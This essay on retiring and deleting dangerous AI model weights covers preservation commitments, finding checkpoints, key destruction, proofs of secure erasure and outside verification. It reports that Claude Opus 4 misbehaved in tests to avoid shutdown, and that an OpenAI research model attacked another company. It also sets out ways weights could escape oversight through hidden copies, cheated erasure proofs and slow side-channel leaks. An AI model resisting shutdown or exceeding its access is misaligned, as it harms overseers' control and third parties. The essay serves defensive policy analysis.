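When Anthropic retires a model, it withdraws the model from service but keeps the weights. It wants to be able to study old models later and perhaps make them available again to people who value them. It also raises the possibility, which it calls speculative, that models have welfare of their own. Its safety reason comes from fictional test scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 faced replacement. The model strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, but when it had no other option, it misbehaved to avoid shutdown. Anthropic hopes that retiring models in ways they find less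 concerning will reduce this behaviour. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

The commitment does not mention models built only for research. The model that Anthropic trained on 80 tasks with flawed scoring was presumably never in significant internal use, so the company could delete it without breaking the commitment. It is less clear whether helpful-only models are covered, because a small team may rely on one for a year or more and Anthropic has not defined "significant". Anthropic cannot delete Claude Mythos 5 under the commitment, because it has the same weights as the publicly released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic describes preservation as a small, low-cost step, which is true of storage, but guarding a model of that kind for the life of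 the company could be expensive.

It is also unclear what would happen if the company failed. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic could arrange for someone else to take over the weights until they are safe to release. The developer of a dangerous model should settle this early, since a bankrupt company's assets normally go to whoever buys them. The developer could name a successor to hold the key, or leave instructions to destroy it.

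A programme can set a retention period for a research-only model when it creates the model, based on the model's purpose. It might keep a helpful-only model until it has tested the next version, and a model involved in an incident until outside investigators have finished. A court or regulator may require it to keep evidence for longer. Otherwise, the programme should delete the model by default when the period ends, and anyone who wants an extension should have to give a new reason to someone outside the project. Without such a rule, temporary retention could last for decades, as it has for the smallpox stocks.

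### Finding every copy

To delete a model, a developer has to find many files. During training, engineers regularly save checkpoints, snapshots of the weights that let them resume after a crash. A 60-day run that saves one checkpoint a day leaves 60 models, and the last few are probably almost as capable as the finished one. Backup systems may have copied any of these. Other teams may have made compressed versions to run on cheaper hardware, or sent the weights to an outside partner.

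OpenAI missed one version of its research model until 29 July. It described that version as a "low-traffic" checkpoint, which may explain why staff overlooked it. A search that starts with the models people are using will tend to miss checkpoints like this one.

The developer must decide separately what to do with models fine-tuned from the dangerous one. If a team trains a dangerous model further for a harmless purpose, the new model probably keeps much of the dangerous ability. The developer may also need to consider the weights the dangerous model was trained from, because models in one family often start from the same partly trained weights and differ only in later training. Deleting the final version leaves those shared weights in place, and the developer may be using them for its next product. When it announces that a model is gone, it therefore has to say which weights it has deleted.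 Partners can delete their copies and confirm this in writing, but the developer can seldom check.

Even a single known file is difficult to delete from flash storage, which most modern drives use. When a computer overwrites a file, the drive usually writes the new data elsewhere and marks the old area as free, so the old data can survive for some time. *Schemes for Privacy Data Destruction in a NAND Flash Memory* (2020) explains that anyone checking a deletion has to search these unassigned areas as well as the assigned ones, and clear any temporary copies in working memory. According to *Security of IoT Device* (2022), the most reliable check is to read every physical block on the drive, but the time and cost make this impractical.

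### Destroying the key

Encryption can avoid some of this work. If a developer encrypts the weights from the start, every backup and leftover fragment is unreadable without the key. A typical key is 32 bytes long, and special hardware can use it without revealing it. To delete the model, the developer destroys the key, which makes every encrypted copy useless, including forgotten copies and those already stolen.

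Destroying the encryption key fails if a readable copy of the weights exists anywhere. The weights were readable in memory whenever anyone used the model. A researcher may have saved an unencrypted copy to test something, or a partner may have encrypted its copy with a different key. The key may also have a backup. Destroying it is therefore most reliable for a model that has stayed on a few well-controlled machines since its first checkpoint, and least reliable for one that many teams passed around before anyone realised it was dangerous.

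Changing keys, as OpenAI began to do, leaves the developer able to run the model. If the developer encrypts the file again with a new key, someone who has only the old key can't open the new version, but the old key still opens any old copy that the developer missed. The result is an encrypted archive, which suits a model that investigators may need.

A developer can make such an archive harder to misuse by splitting the key. A well-known mathematical method lets it give five people one share each, so that any three can rebuild the key but two learn nothing about it. If outsiders hold at least three of the shares, the company can't reopen the archive by itself. Destroying any three shares then makes the model unrecoverable, provided nobody has kept a copy of one.

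Deleting a model's weights may leave the means to make it again. OpenAI made its most dangerous version of gpt-oss from a public model, using training data and a training method. If OpenAI deleted that version but kept the data and code, it could make a similar model again, and so could anyone who stole them. To remove the capability, a programme also has to delete or restrict the data and code, although its staff will still remember the method.

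This also makes deletion less of a loss for science. A team studying a model organism can keep the training recipe and train a new one later. If the trait doesn't come back, the original result may have been a fluke. After an incident, a rebuilt model is a poor substitute for the original, because training involves chance and conditions change. To reproduce its research model, OpenAI would have to recreate the accidental message board and internet access on purpose, and the new model might still behave differently.

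### Asking a machine to prove it is empty

When a partner finishes testing a dangerous model and says that it has wiped the machine, an inspector can check the claim with a method from computer science called a proof of secure erasure. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) describes the simplest version, in which the inspector sends the machine enough random data to fill its entire writable memory and expects to get the same data back.

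Imagine a device with 80 gigabytes of memory that still secretly holds a 60-gigabyte model.

1. The inspector generates 80 gigabytes of random data, keeps a copy, and sends it to the device.
2. The device has only 20 gigabytes free. Random data can't be compressed, so to store all of it the device must overwrite the model.
3. The inspector asks for the data back and compares it with the copy.
4. If the device kept the model, it has lost 60 gigabytes of the random data and would have to guess it. The chance of guessing even 100 missing bits is about 1 in a million trillion trillion.

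The inspector can save time by asking for small pieces from random positions. If the device has discarded 1% of the data, 1,000 requests will detect the loss more than 99.99% of the time.

A device could cheat by keeping the model, passing the random data to another computer, and fetching each piece when the inspector asks for it. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, note that this easily defeats such protocols, so most designs assume that the device is cut off from outside help. Their three protocols require only that communication with the helper be relatively slow. An inspector could then detect cheating because the answers would arrive late.

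AI servers are much harder to check than a single device. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* considers how to apply the method to Nvidia's GB200 system, which has many separate memories. The inspector has to fill them all at once, or an operator could move the model from one disk to the next just ahead of the wipe. Some memory can't be wiped, for example because it holds drivers and keys the system needs. Filling 80 gigabytes over a 10-gigabit connection takes about a minute, but a petabyte of storage takes more than nine days, unless the inspector uses many connections or generates the random data on site.

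A successful proof shows that the memory the inspector filled held nothing else at that moment. The partner could have copied the model to a portable drive the night before and still passed without cheating. The method is most useful when the inspector already has good reason to think the weights never left the machine, or when a developer wants to return rented hardware without leaving any data on it.

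### What outside inspectors could check

Researchers have proposed many ways to verify an international agreement on AI. Some could help check what a developer has kept, but most aim to detect large-scale training or use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) separates two tasks, confirming that declared computing is what the operator says it is and confirming that no undeclared computing exists. Confirming that a model has been deleted is more like the second task, but harder, because a stored model does no computing.

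Chip inspections would reveal little about stored models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests counting chips by their unique identifiers and comparing a data centre's power use with what the declared chips should draw. If 10,000 chips draw 10 megawatts, an undeclared server with eight more would add less than 0.1%, which an inspector would hardly notice. That server could be enough to run a large model, and a model stored on an unplugged disk uses no power.

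The same work discusses having chips record snapshots of the weights during training and re-running parts of the training to check the record. This could be more useful for retired models because it would show that a model had existed. With a reliable list of training runs, outsiders could ask what happened to each model, including those they had never heard of. The list would miss models trained before the recording began or on chips that didn't take part.

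Inspectors could also monitor the data centre's cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes devices on every cable in and out that compute a hash of the traffic, a short code that would almost certainly change if the data did. An auditor keeps the hashes and can later demand the original data for a private check. The operator can't substitute harmless data, because its hash wouldn't match. This could provide good evidence that nobody sent the weights out over those cables after the devices were installed, but it couldn't rule out an earlier transfer or a copy carried out on a drive.

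*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes using similar records to check that a data centre runs only permitted models. Random checks might catch a developer running a model it had promised to stop using, but they wouldn't reveal a copy that nobody ran.

A determined state could try to get around the cables. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from MIRI, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, considers states that hide hardware inside servers where even a trained inspector wouldn't find it. Its defences would allow leaks of a few kilobits a second, because these are too slow to be useful for the covert training they are meant to prevent. At five kilobits a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 50 years to leak. But a one-gigabyte add-on that makes a public model dangerous would take less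 than three weeks, so a limit that is safe for large models may be too loose for some of the files a defensive programme holds.

The weakest point is computing outside the monitored data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and concludes that, as violations require less computing, finding hidden facilities becomes unworkable before other kinds of enforcement do. Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A site just below that size could hold more than 1,000 eight-chip servers. The research organisation Epoch AI located only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips when it catalogued the largest data centres, though it traced 15.7 million to an owner.

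People may be better sources than satellites for finding a hidden model, because a secret copy needs no special building but at least one person usually knows about it. Most of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include protections for whistleblowers, and several include interviews with staff. The strongest evidence of a deletion, though still short of proof, would probably combine a record of the model's training and copies, witnesses who saw the key destroyed, and private interviews with the engineers who had access.

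Outsiders have much less than this today. METR did not investigate OpenAI's remedial measures, so it repeated the company's statement about locking the model away without verifying it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not apply to a model used only inside a company.

### When a model is no longer worth guarding

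A developer doesn't have to guard every old model forever, because open-weight models catch up. Estimates in 2026 put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones overall, and four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Once a thief could download an equally capable model, stealing the old one would add little danger.

Suppose public models will match a closed model in six months, and a theft is equally likely at any time until then. A thief who takes the weights on the first day gains a six-month lead, which shrinks to one month if the theft happens after five months. Deleting the model after three months would remove only a quarter of the expected lead. Most of the danger therefore comes early, when researchers also most need the model. Good security in those early months reduces the harm from theft more than deleting the model promptly at the end.

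The estimates can mislead a developer that applies them to its own models, because the lag is normally measured from a closed model's public release and the developer has the weights earlier. If the developer finishes a model three months before release and the lag is four months, someone who steals the weights as soon as they are finished has a lead of about seven months. An internal model that is never released may have no obvious public equivalent.

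The lag in some subjects can also differ greatly from the average. A developer may keep hazardous biology out of an open-weight model's training data, which would leave the model further behind in biology than in programming. Open-weight models may also match a closed model on standard tests but be worse at long, messy tasks, especially if their developers trained them with those tests in mind. And the lag depends on a fairly small number of companies continuing to release the weights of their best models.

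The lag is least informative about models specially trained to be dangerous. If a developer trains a closed model to excel at designing weapons, general progress in public models may not reproduce that skill for years. If the chance of theft is 1% each year, a model kept for ten years has a nearly 10% chance of being stolen, and the thief might gain almost as much in the last year as in the first. The developer should therefore delete the model as soon as researchers have answered the question that justified creating it.

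For other models, a comparison is better than a date. The developer can take the strongest open-weight model, remove its refusals, give it the training that a capable attacker could afford, and test it against the stored model on the dangerous tasks. If the two models perform about equally, the developer can reduce the stored model's protection to the level of its ordinary commercial secrets and reassign the staff and isolated machines to newer models. If the stored model is still clearly better, the developer can repeat the test in a few months.

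Such a result would justify relaxing the protection against theft, but tests would still need the same containment. OpenAI's research model attacked another company because of its behavior as well as its capabilities. By 2027 thieves may be able to download an equally skilled model, but if OpenAI lets investigators run the old model again, the sandbox will need to be as strong as it would have needed to be in July 2026.
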